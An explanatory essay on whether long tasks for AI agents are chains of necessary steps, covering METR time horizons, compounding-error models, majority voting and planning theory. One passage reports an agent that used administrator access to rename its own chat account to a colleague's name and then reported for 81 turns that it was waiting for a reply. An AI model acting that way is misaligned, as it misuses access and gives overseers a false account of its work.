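# Whether long tasks really decompose into necessary sequential steps for AI agents

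## What it means for a task to be a chain of necessary steps

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop. It reads an instruction, chooses an action such as searching a folder or running a program, reads the result, and repeats until it stops. Agents fail more often on long tasks than on short ones. A common explanation is that a long task is a chain of necessary steps, so small error rates compound. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would get through ten steps about 60% of the time, and through a hundred less than 1% of the time.

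The arithmetic is right, but it applies to only one kind of task. Real tasks may offer more than one way around an obstacle, include unnecessary parts, or leave room to correct a mistake before it does damage. Which kind is more common affects how quickly agents are likely to master longer tasks and where their supervisors should look for errors.

### How researchers measure the length of a task

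A task's length here means how long it takes a person. This definition follows METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on 170 tasks, most of them in software, and gave the same tasks to AI agents. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing stock trades run 30 times faster.

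The people made more than 800 attempts, 2,529 hours of work altogether. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that keeps one very slow worker from dominating the figure. For 21 tasks that nobody had timed, the researchers made an estimate. Each agent then tried each task about eight times, the researchers scored every attempt as a success or a failure, and they fitted a curve to the results:

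p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the agent's chance of success, and t is the time a skilled human takes to do the task. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon, h, is the value of t at which it succeeds half the time. (When t equals h, the bracket is zero, and σ of zero is one half.) OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and its o3, from 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Horizons doubled about every seven months over that period, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the progress since. Horizons for 80% success were four to six times shorter than those for 50%.

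In a note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) describes the time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. An agent with a two-hour horizon usually works much faster than a person, and its chance of success varies between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

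The equation has no term for steps. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (Filan, 2026), David Rein, a co-author of the original paper, said that one intuition behind the measure is the number of actions a task requires, though he called that idea mushy and hard to pin down. He also said that one long task, breaking a modified version of an old hashing algorithm, depends more on expertise than on a long series of actions. Human time covers everything a successful person does, including dead ends and corrections that the task did not require.

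Some statistical evidence suggests that the time a task takes a human is a poor measure of how many steps it has, at least over part of the range. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AIs hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose close to linearly elsewhere. If each extra minute brought more steps that could go wrong, a 30-minute task should be clearly harder than a 3-minute one. The flat stretch may be a quirk of the tasks in that range, but it is still a reason not to treat minutes as a count of steps.

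METR counts work as a single task only if it can't be trivially split into independent pieces, so 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. This definition is sensible, but it excludes the most loosely connected work, so results from METR's tasks can't show how common tightly connected tasks are in general.

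### A ten-step bug fix

A small example makes it easier to see what the inside of a task can look like. It comes from Hu Wei (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, a design proposal for software that runs agents. The proposal contains no experiments, but it spells out exactly which step waits for which. An agent has to fix a login bug in a Python program and bring the documentation up to date:

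1. Search for the login files.
2. Search for the helper files.
3. Read the login file (after 1).
4. Read the helper file (after 2).
5. Work out the cause of the bug (after both 3 and 4).
6. Apply patch A (after 5).
7. Apply patch B, which takes a different approach (after 5).
8. Run the tests (after 6 or 7, whichever works).
9. Update the documentation (after 5).
10. Write a report (after both 8 and 9).

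The steps are numbered in order, but not every step depends on the one before it. The two searches are independent, and the documentation can proceed during the patching. The patches are alternatives, so only one has to succeed.

The critical path, the longest sequence of steps that must wait for one another, limits the speed of the job. Here it has six steps: search, read, find the cause, patch, test and report. Extra help therefore cannot finish the work in fewer than six rounds. Software that starts every step as soon as its inputs are ready would take six rounds, by Hu Wei's count. An ordinary agent that does one thing at a time, and whose first patch fails, takes eleven turns.

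### Five claims in one word

People who call a task a chain usually make several claims at once:

1. The task divides into steps.
2. Every step is necessary: no successful way of doing the task leaves it out.
3. The order is fixed.
4. Failures are independent: getting one step wrong does not change the chance of getting another wrong.
5. No failure can be repaired, so the first one ends the attempt.

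The philosopher Toby Ord combines several of these claims in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). To explain why agents fail on long tasks, he imagines a long sequence of subtasks, each with a constant and independent chance of failure, all of which the agent must get right. That would produce a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each further minute of human time. Ord draws the fifth claim from the data, inferring that current agents seem not to be very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

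Some of these claims can be true of a task while others are false. Someone compiling a reading list might run a dozen searches. The work divides into steps, but any one search could be skipped, the searches can run in any order, a poor search can be retried, and one badly chosen keyword can spoil several searches at once.

When a programmer renames a function throughout a large program, every step is necessary, because the program breaks if one use of the old name remains. The programmer can still go through the files in any order. A missed file is a recoverable error, because the compiler will report any remaining uses. A careless search pattern may also miss a whole group of files at once.

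Drafts of a letter come in a fixed order, because a draft must exist before anyone can revise it, but the writer may stop after the first. Mistakes carry over from one draft to the next until somebody corrects them, which is the reason to write a second draft.

Steps can fail independently without being necessary, sequential or irreversible. If three unrelated servers host the same file, an outage at one doesn't affect the others. A download from any one of them is enough, the servers can be tried in any order, and a broken download can be restarted. Irreversible steps also need not be necessary, sequential or independent. A person who emails a news tip to twenty journalists can't take the messages back, but only one journalist has to be interested, and the order of the emails doesn't matter. The failures aren't independent because a dull opening line would make all twenty emails fail.

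Strictly speaking, a chain combines four of the claims: the task has steps, all of them are necessary, they come in a fixed order, and failing any one ends the attempt. People who measure the reliability of each step separately and then multiply the results must also assume that the steps are independent.

One recorded run shows how far an agent can depart from the necessary steps. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. Logged in to the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for an answer. The errors compounded. An administrator could have changed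 the account name back, but rewinding the agent's memory to an earlier point would not have fixed it, because the new name was stored in the chat system.

### What each structure does to the chance of success

When all the steps must succeed and their failures are independent, the chance of success is the product of the separate chances:

P(all succeed) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

This formula does not depend on the order of the steps. Doing the two searches at the same time makes the bug fix faster but does not change its chance of success.

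With alternatives, the attempt fails only if every one of them fails:

P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Between the two lie tasks that call for at least k successes out of n. If each has the same chance p, one adds up the chances of exactly k successes, exactly k + 1, and so on up to n:

P(at least k of n) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of n. Suppose that finding the cause of the login bug took evidence from five log files, and that the agent had an 80% chance of making sense of each. If it had to understand all five, it would succeed 33% of the time. If any three were enough, the figure would be 94%.

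Now give every step of the bug fix a reliability of 95%, with independent failures. A patch succeeds if it really removes the bug.

| How the task works | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| All ten steps must succeed | 0.95¹⁰ | 0.60 |
| One patch is enough | 0.95⁸ × (1 − 0.05²) | 0.66 |
| One patch is enough and the documentation is optional | 0.95⁷ × (1 − 0.05²) | 0.70 |
| One patch is enough, and the agent notices every failed step and retries it once | 0.9975⁸ × (1 − 0.0025²) | 0.98 |

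In Hu Wei's version of the example, the report has to wait for the documentation. The third row changes this slightly by describing a client who would accept the fix without the documentation.

Repair raises the success rate far more than branching here, because retries help at every step while the alternative patch helps at only one point in the task. One retry lifts a step's success rate from 95% to 99.75%, since the step now fails only if both tries fail. With retries alone, and all ten steps still necessary, the whole task's success probability would be about 0.975, almost as high as in the last row.

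The last row is also the most generous, because it assumes that the agent notices every failure and that a second try is as likely to succeed as the first. If the agent noticed only half of its failures, success would drop from 0.98 to 0.81. Even half may be optimistic for some systems. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs and found that in 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. These figures, which rely on annotation by a language model, show that an agent can continue despite having evidence of a mistake. They can't give the overall rate of repair, because a sample of failed runs leaves out every run that an agent rescued.

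The two patches may also fail for the same reason, perhaps because both rely on the same mistaken idea of how the login library behaves. If they always failed together, the task would succeed 63% of the time whether it required one patch or both. A retry can fail in the same way when the agent repeats the reasoning that led it wrong. GPT-5's results on tasks of about two hours suggest that this is a serious problem for whole attempts. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, all six attempts would fail on about 2% of tasks, but GPT-5 failed all six on about a third.

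When the steps in a chain fail for shared reasons, their failures tend to fall in the same runs, so the whole chain succeeds more often than it would if they failed independently. Suppose a task has ten necessary steps, each of which succeeds 95% of the time when tested separately. The task would succeed about 60% of the time if the failures were independent, 95% if they always fell in the same runs, and 50% if they never did. Multiplying the steps' success rates gives the exact figure without assuming independence only if each rate is the chance that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps did, which is harder to measure than the reliability of a step on its own.

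### The level of detail

All of these numbers depend on how the task is divided into steps. Hu Wei's ten steps could easily be thirty, since reading the login file, for instance, splits into finding it, opening it and reading the lines. If each of the thirty steps is still 95% reliable, the chance of finishing drops to 0.21, although the job has not changed. Getting back to 0.60 would take about 98.3% reliability per step. So "95% per step" means little without knowing how big a step is. Ord avoids this problem by measuring risk per minute of the time a human would need, so a 60-minute task has the same chance of success as six 10-minute tasks in a row.

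Which steps are necessary also depends on the level of detail at which the task is described, so rescaling the error rates does not settle the question. "Repair the login code" is a step in every successful run, but a particular patch is not necessary if another would work. Hardly any single command or line of code is necessary, while "do the task" always is. The same work will therefore tend to look like a chain when described in broad stages and mostly like a set of choices when described command by command. Both descriptions are valid, but they need different error rates.

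How a task is divided into steps also affects what people can learn from a failure. Hu Wei points out that merging the two searches into one step hides the fact that they could run in parallel, and makes it unclear which search went wrong. A workable step has a result that somebody could judge right or wrong, and the same task can be divided into such steps in quite different ways.

Even the number of steps in a task depends partly on whether a person or an agent does it. According to METR, agents usually take fewer actions than people on tasks the agents complete, because they often write code in one go and have less to look up.

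The log of a finished run can't show whether a task is a chain of necessary steps, because an agent that takes one action at a time produces a sequence whatever order the task allowed. In Hu Wei's eleven-turn run, the agent searched for login files before helper files, but nothing required that order. The log also includes a patch that didn't work and the round of tests it failed, so only nine of the eleven turns belong to the successful route. Wang and colleagues also distinguish the length a task requires from the length of an actual run, since repeated failures can stretch twenty operations into eighty.

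A log is better evidence that a step was unnecessary than that it was necessary. One successful run without patch A proves that patch A was not necessary. Even a hundred successful runs that all include the search for helper files would not prove the search necessary, since the agents may all have the same habits.

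## The case that long tasks are chains

The chain argument began with text rather than tasks. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and each new token depends on the ones before it. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist then at New York University and Meta, argued that this dooms long answers. In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a lecture at Harvard, he supposed that every token has some probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then:

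P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 1%, the chance drops to 50% after about 70 tokens, roughly a short paragraph. LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)" and wanted to replace these models with systems that plan an answer before putting it into words.

The formula depends on some strong assumptions. LeCun himself called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption" in an interview from the same month (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but lists two more assumptions: the error rate is the same at every position, and the model never recovers from an error.

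That last one was doubtful from the start. A commenter on *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed* pointed out that a model reasoning in writing can state a wrong answer and then correct it. Many tokens can also be swapped for others without harm, which is why *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) gives a small set of key tokens their own, higher error rate.

The formula could fail for tokens in a text and still hold for steps in a task, because an agent that misdiagnoses a bug does more damage than one that picks a clumsy word. The agent may also get no sign that the diagnosis was wrong.

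### A half-life for agents

LeCun assumed an error rate. Ord inferred one from METR's results, using survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last before they fail. Its basic quantity is S(t), the chance that something is still going at time t. If the hazard rate has the same value λ throughout, then:

S(t) = e^(−λt)

(Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not LeCun's error rate.) Radioactive atoms decay this way, and so they have a half-life, the time after which half of them are left. An agent with a constant hazard rate would have one too, equal to its 50% time horizon:

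T₅₀ = ln 2 / λ

Task length is measured by how long a human would take. An agent with a half-life of one hour would succeed on half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. After three hours' worth of work without a failure, the agent's chance of getting through the next hour would be the same as it was at the start. Ord remarks that this would be surprising in something that reasons.

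The argument doesn't depend on how finely anyone cuts up the task. For two pieces of length a and b:

e^(−λ(a + b)) = e^(−λa) × e^(−λb)

Dividing a task into smaller steps produces more of them, but each has a proportionally lower risk of failure. However, λ is only an average, and it doesn't identify any actual step.

A constant hazard rate makes a prediction that METR's data can test. The longest task an agent can do with a success rate of q is:

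T_q = T₅₀ × ln q / ln 0.5

For q = 0.8, the ratio is 0.322. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise in the data.

The exponential curve seems to fit the other agents less closely. Their 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, while the curve predicts a gap of about three times. The wider gap means that their success rates fall more gradually than the curve does. Later curve fits suggest the same, and Ord accepted in 2026 that agents' hazard rates decline as a task goes on.

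If the constant failure rate held, agents would be reliable only on very short tasks. By Ord's figures, the 99% horizon is about 1/70 of the 50% horizon, and the 99.9% horizon is about 1/700. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, those horizons would be 51 seconds and 5 seconds.

Ord drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents and compared them with METR's own curves by eye. The exponentials fitted some agents better and others worse, and did about equally well overall. He preferred them because they are simpler, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two. He called the fit "indirect evidence" that "tasks are made up of many sequential subtasks", and that success "requires succeeding at every individual component".

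The data don't show that the subtasks are sequential, because the product of their chances of success is the same in any order. The curve compares success on short tasks with success on long ones, so the risk "in each minute" describes that comparison, not when agents failed during a task. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers an explanation without subtasks that fits the data about as well.

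Ord called the results "merely suggestive of a constant hazard rate", asked for a formal statistical test, and said nobody knew whether the pattern would hold on other tasks. METR's tasks all had automatic scoring, involved no other agents and put few limits on resources, so they leave out much ordinary work.

Ord also noticed that people's results didn't fit a constant hazard rate. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant hazard rate, their success rate should have fallen to about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggests this may be because people are better at correcting subtasks that went wrong earlier. If so, the tasks do allow mistakes to be repaired, and they behave like chains more because of how 2025 agents work than because of the tasks themselves.

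The other explanation for a falling hazard rate is a statistical illusion. If half the people have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of four hours, average success falls from 100% to 28% over the first four hours, a factor of 3.6. Over the next four it falls to 13%, a factor of 2.2, because by then nearly all the successes come from the stronger group. The average hazard rate falls even though each person's rate is constant. The same happens if some tasks are riskier per minute than others. An agent's falling hazard rate therefore counts against Ord's simple curve, but it doesn't prove that individual tasks aren't chains.

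METR also found that the 50% and 80% horizons doubled at almost the same pace, every 212 and 213 days respectively, but this isn't evidence that long tasks are chains. The two horizons should double at the same pace if each new generation of agents cuts the hazard rate by the same factor at all task lengths. As Ord points out, that holds whether or not the hazard rate is constant.

*5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, by a co-author of METR's time horizon paper, says that compounding failure is "definitely part of the explanation". It adds that agents seem to have different horizons in different fields, which a simple failure rate per step can't explain.

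### Missing abilities instead of random slips

Ord's model is easiest to picture as an agent that can do every step but sometimes makes a mistake. GPT-5's results on tasks of about two hours don't fit this picture, because on most of them it either always succeeded or always failed.

*A (Slightly) Mechanistic Theory for Exponentially Increasing AI Time Horizons?* (Sourbut, 2026) keeps the mathematics of the chain but gives a different cause of failure. It treats each task as a set of requirements drawn from a large pool. The agent can't meet some of the requirements in the pool, perhaps because it has never come across anything similar. A longer task draws more requirements, so it is more likely to include one of these. If h is the share of the pool that the agent can't meet, the chance of completing a task with n requirements is (1 − h)ⁿ, the same formula as LeCun's.

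Suppose an agent can meet 98% of the requirements in a pool, and each task draws 34 of them. It can meet all the requirements in about half the tasks, since 0.98³⁴ is 0.50, so it will succeed every time on those and fail every time on the rest. If it could instead meet every requirement but failed on 2% of them at random, it would succeed about half the time on every task. The average success rate is the same in both cases at every task length, so the success curve can't distinguish them, but repeated attempts at the same task can. GPT-5's results fall somewhere in between, and Sourbut allows for borderline requirements that an agent meets only on some attempts.

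This is probably the most defensible version of the chain position, because it claims only that every requirement is necessary. The requirements can be met in any order, and an agent that makes a mistake and fixes it has still met the requirement, so the model already accounts for repair. The model can also explain why an agent's horizon differs between fields, since each field has its own pool and the agent may know one much better than another.

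Nobody has listed the requirements in the pool. Sourbut uses human time as a rough substitute for their number, and he mentions ways this could go wrong. Long tasks may repeat the same kind of work, so eight hours of labelling photographs has hardly more distinct requirements than ten minutes of it. They may also offer more alternative routes, in which case failing at something on one route doesn't matter. On the other hand, keeping a long plan coherent may be harder than any of its parts. Unless the requirements are identified before the agent fails, it's easy to explain any failure by saying that the task must have contained one the agent couldn't meet.

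### How far a small improvement goes

LeCun used the multiplication of errors to argue that long answers were out of reach. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same assumptions to reach a much more hopeful conclusion. Let p be the chance of getting a step right, constant and independent of the other steps, and suppose that the model never corrects itself. It completes H steps with probability p^H. To find the number of steps at which its success rate is s, set the two equal and take logarithms:

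p^H = s

H × ln p = ln s

H = ln s / ln p

This is their Proposition 1 (they round H up to a whole number). For a success rate of 50%, it gives:

| Chance of getting a step right | Number of steps at 50% success |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

When p is close to 1, H is roughly ln 2 / (1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the length of the chain. A test of single steps would show an improvement from 99% to 99.9% as less than one percentage point, although the model could now do tasks ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues argue that progress can appear to slow on short tests while the length of task models can manage is still growing exponentially.

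They then tested how models do on a chain that requires no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. Each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. It had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

All but the smallest models were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best of these, Qwen3-32B, had the correct total in fewer than half of its runs. At a steady 99% accuracy per turn, that drop would have taken 69 turns. The models had almost no trouble looking up numbers or adding pairs of numbers when the researchers tested these tasks separately. Keeping track of the total while doing both was much harder, so accuracy on the separate tasks was a poor predictor of accuracy on the whole step.

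Accuracy also got worse as the runs went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. When the history was entirely correct, smaller models still did worse than on the first turn, apparently because the conversation had become long, but the largest models had almost no trouble. However, the models, including the largest, made more new mistakes when the history contained more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and the likely continuation of a text full of mistakes may be another mistake.

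Errors are therefore not independent, but this doesn't affect whether a model completes a true chain. Sinha and colleagues counted a run as failed from its first mistake, and self-conditioning can't cause that mistake because the history contains no earlier ones. Self-conditioning does matter for tasks that could survive one mistake, because one mistake tends to bring others. It also makes multiplying the average accuracy of each turn misleading, since the later averages include runs that had already gone wrong.

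Self-conditioning may also occur in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read notes on failed runs from three tests of agents and judged that something like it appeared in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (a simulated household). These are rough estimates, because people can disagree about which steps were wrong on such tasks.

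Models trained to reason before they answer didn't show the effect. At turn 100, the reasoning versions of Qwen3 were about as accurate after a history of only wrong answers as after a history of only correct ones. Asking models to check their own totals worked less well. It helped some at first, but it filled their context windows, and the reasoning models sometimes made new mistakes while checking.

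Reasoning also made much longer chains possible. Another test gave the models many words at once and measured how many they could add up with at least 80% success. None of the models that answered directly got past six, while Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If GPT-5's error rate were constant and its errors independent, it would make about one mistake in every 10,000 additions. These models still write one token after another, so LeCun was wrong about how much they could improve without a major redesign.

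These results don't show that ordinary tasks are chains, because the researchers designed the test task to be one. Every word counted toward the total, the words came in a set order, and one wrong total was enough to fail. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic task may have several correct plans and that its mistakes may be easy to undo.

### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses a far longer chain, the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes, and must move the stack to another peg one disk at a time without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models usually managed five or six disks but failed almost completely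 with more.

If only the shortest solution counts and no errors are allowed, the task is a true chain. Every move is necessary, the order is fixed, and a single wrong move ends the attempt. (Someone playing at home could take a bad move back.)

The researchers split the task as finely as possible, using a separate call to a language model for each move. The model received the strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It had to give the next move and the resulting position, which then went to the next call. No call had to read a long history, so old mistakes and clutter couldn't build up in the model's input.

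They also had the model answer every question several times. It kept answering until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. Suppose that a single answer is right with probability p, and that all the wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case for the vote. The chance that the right answer wins is:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

The chance of solving the whole puzzle is the chance of getting one move right, raised to the power of 1,048,575. If each answer had a 99.9% chance of being right and the model gave only one answer per move, it would make about a thousand mistakes. With k = 3, the chance of a wrong move falls to about one in a billion, and the chance of solving the whole puzzle rises to 99.9%. Longer chains need few extra votes because k grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

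This calculation depends on errors being independent from one vote to the next. To make errors less correlated, the researchers discarded answers that ran past 750 tokens or broke the required format, since both were signs of confused reasoning. This reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. A few moves still had unusually high error rates for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting.

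The system solved the puzzle without error using GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model that doesn't reason before answering. So even a true chain of a million steps is manageable if each step is simple and repetition can catch errors before they affect later steps. The steps still form a chain, but the votes within each step are alternatives, so one wrong vote need not make the step fail.

Majority voting doesn't fix errors in all long chains. It helped only slightly when Sinha and colleagues tried it on their running totals. Voting works if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one and the wrong ones don't keep recurring. It can't give a model an ability it lacks, so it would do little for the impossible requirements in Sourbut's pool.

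The puzzle also has advantages that open-ended work usually lacks. People have long known how to solve it, and a short program can do it. Meyerson and colleagues put the strategy in the prompt, and the only other information the model needed was a brief description of the disks. They say they tested only whether the model could carry out a plan, not whether it could find one. They leave open whether there are important problems that can't be divided into such small steps.

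This would be much harder in ordinary work, such as fixing the login bug from the earlier example. Nobody can write down the right sequence of steps before finding the cause, so there are no steps to hand out one at a time. Two good patches may have no lines in common, and a vote that counts only identical answers would treat them as different answers. If most votes went to the same wrong diagnosis, the system would adopt it and could then carry out every later step perfectly without fixing the bug.

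## The case that long tasks branch and allow repair

Few jobs have rules as strict as those of the Towers of Hanoi experiment, in which one wrong move ended the attempt. The strongest opposing position is that successful runs of a long task have only a few results in common, that an agent can reach most of those results by several routes, and that most mistakes delay the agent without ending the attempt. If so, agents fail at long tasks largely because they don't notice or correct fixable mistakes.

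### Steps that every plan shares

Automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions, has exact definitions for much of this. A planning task has a starting situation, a goal and a list of possible actions. Each action has preconditions (facts that must hold before it can happen) and effects (facts it makes true or false). A plan is any sequence of actions that leads from the starting situation to the goal. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, 2011) defines a landmark as a fact that is true at some point in every plan.

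Actions can be landmarks too. *Counting and Reasoning with Plans* (Speck, Hecher and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a disorganised researcher who has to speak at a conference. One plan is to wake up, get ready, go to the conference and give the talk. Another skips getting ready, so that step is optional. The other three steps are necessary because both plans include them.

*The LAMA Planner* (2014), a paper on planning software, accounts for alternatives with disjunctive landmarks, sets of facts of which at least one must be true at some point. In the login bug example, neither patch is a landmark, but "patch A or patch B is in place" is a disjunctive one. Defining landmarks as facts also makes it easier to choose a level of detail, because "the repository is on this computer" can be necessary even though no particular command for copying it is.

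*ACPBench* (2024), a test of reasoning about plans, points out that a single plan lacking a fact proves that the fact isn't a landmark. Proving that a fact is a landmark requires ruling out every plan without it. Hoffmann and colleagues show that this is PSPACE-complete, as hard as deciding whether a task has any plan. No known method does it quickly for every task, so planning software uses approximations. Speck and colleagues show that a reasonable limit on plan length makes the problem somewhat easier, though still hard.

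A limit on turns can make an optional step necessary by ruling out the longer plans that avoid it. An agent that must stop after 30 turns may therefore face more necessary steps than an agent doing the same task with no limit.

Speck and colleagues also counted plans for tasks from planning competitions. Among the tasks they could count, the median had more than 100 plans at the best known length, and more than a million when plans could be 50% longer. At the longer limit, their best method could count the plans for only 170 of 1,094 tasks. These counts are weaker evidence of branching than they look, because they treat every order of the same actions as a separate plan. Ten necessary actions that can go in any order make 3,628,800 plans.

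It's easy to check whether a finished plan still works without one action, or without two consecutive ones. But checking that every action is needed is NP-hard in general, according to *ACPBench*, because unnecessary actions can come in groups. Suppose a robot moves a box aside and later moves it back. Deleting only the first move makes the second impossible, and deleting only the second leaves the box in the wrong place, but the plan may still work if both are deleted.

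These tests need a complete list of actions and their effects, which nobody has for debugging a large program. Their standard of proof still applies, so anyone who calls a step necessary has to argue that no successful run could do without it.

### Orders that a plan needs

A partial-order plan fixes only some of the orderings among its actions, and it is valid if every sequence that respects those orderings works. Bäckström (2011), in *Computational Aspects of Reordering Plans*, gives the example of a factory that assembles toy cars. The original plan has nine actions in a row and takes 29 time units. Some of its orderings are unnecessary, such as bringing the wheels to the workstation before pressurising the air container. Without them, the plan takes 25 units.

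The factory can't mount the top and the wheels at the same time, because both go onto the same chassis, but either can go first. Mounting the top first saves time, because the tyres can fill with air while the top goes on. Two steps may therefore have to happen one after the other without having a fixed order.

An algorithm can quickly remove orderings from a plan until no more can be removed. Finding the version with the fewest orderings is NP-hard, and Bäckström shows that even approximating it is hard.

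Planning researchers measure the remaining freedom with a quantity called flex. For a plan with n actions, it is:

flex = 1 − (number of ordered pairs) / (n(n − 1) / 2)

Flex measures how freely a plan's actions can be reordered, from 0 for a fixed sequence to 1 for actions that can go in any order. *Execution Flexibility in Automated Planning* (Islam, Noor and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of loosening the order of actions in 3,345 plans from 46 kinds of competition task. A simple method that drops every ordering without a reason behind it gave an average flex of 0.25. Methods that also group actions into blocks reached 0.34. Blocks help when the steps of two jobs can't be mixed but either job can go first, as when a robot with one hand has to put down one box before picking up another.

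By this measure, between two thirds and three quarters of the pairs in these plans still have a fixed order. The login bug example, with one patch instead of two, is more constrained, since only 6 of its 36 pairs can go in either order, a flex of 0.17. So the steps in planning tasks are only partly ordered. However, people wrote these planning tasks as test problems, with actions that always work.

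Some orderings are helpful but not required. In an example from Hoffmann and colleagues, block D sits on block C, and the goal is to have C on A and B on D. Putting B on D straight away achieves half the goal, but B then has to come off again before C can be moved. Hoffmann and colleagues call clearing C first a "reasonable" order. A planner that ignores a reasonable order can still succeed, but it wastes moves. By contrast, every successful plan must follow a necessary order, such as picking up C before putting it on A.

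### Getting back on course

Because order doesn't affect the chance of success, the case against treating a long task as a chain of necessary steps depends more on repair. The best theory of repair comes from imitation learning, in which a system learns to act by copying an expert. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the system's mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length.

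Suppose a task has T steps, each of which can cost at most 1, and the learner picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert visits. A wrong action may take the learner somewhere the expert never went. The learner has no examples to follow there and may go wrong at every remaining step. This can start at any of T steps and cost up to T each time:

extra cost ≤ T × ε × T = T²ε

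Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a lower limit for tasks that allow recovery. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the expert takes over right afterwards. If ε is now the learner's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, then:

extra cost ≤ uTε

For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the first limit is 10. If one wrong action can add at most 3 (u = 3), the second limit is 0.3. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the first limit to 40 and the second to 0.6. If the expert could get back on course within a few steps, u stays small however long the task is. If a wrong action can ruin everything after it, u can be as large as the number of steps, T, and the second limit is then no lower than the first.

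A small u means that someone could recover from a mistake, but the learner may not know how. A learner that has seen only perfect driving may never have seen how to steer back from the edge of the road. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's method, DAgger, addresses this by letting the learner act, asking the expert what to do in the situations the learner reached, adding those answers to the training examples, and training again. It did better than earlier methods at steering in a racing game and playing Super Mario Bros. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still calls it a standard way to reduce compounding errors.

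*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that in the worst case, asking the expert for help gives no advantage over plain copying, because some tasks offer no way to recover from a mistake. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) found that plain copying can often avoid quadratic growth too, if the learner is trained to give a high probability to the expert's actual choices. When the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation, and the learner uses one set of rules throughout the task, the learner's shortfall against the expert grows only in proportion to the task's length. In a simulated walking task, longer runs didn't widen the gap between learner and expert, relative to the total reward. This result doesn't require mistakes to be recoverable, so a learner that avoids quadratic growth may just be making fewer mistakes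 rather than repairing them.

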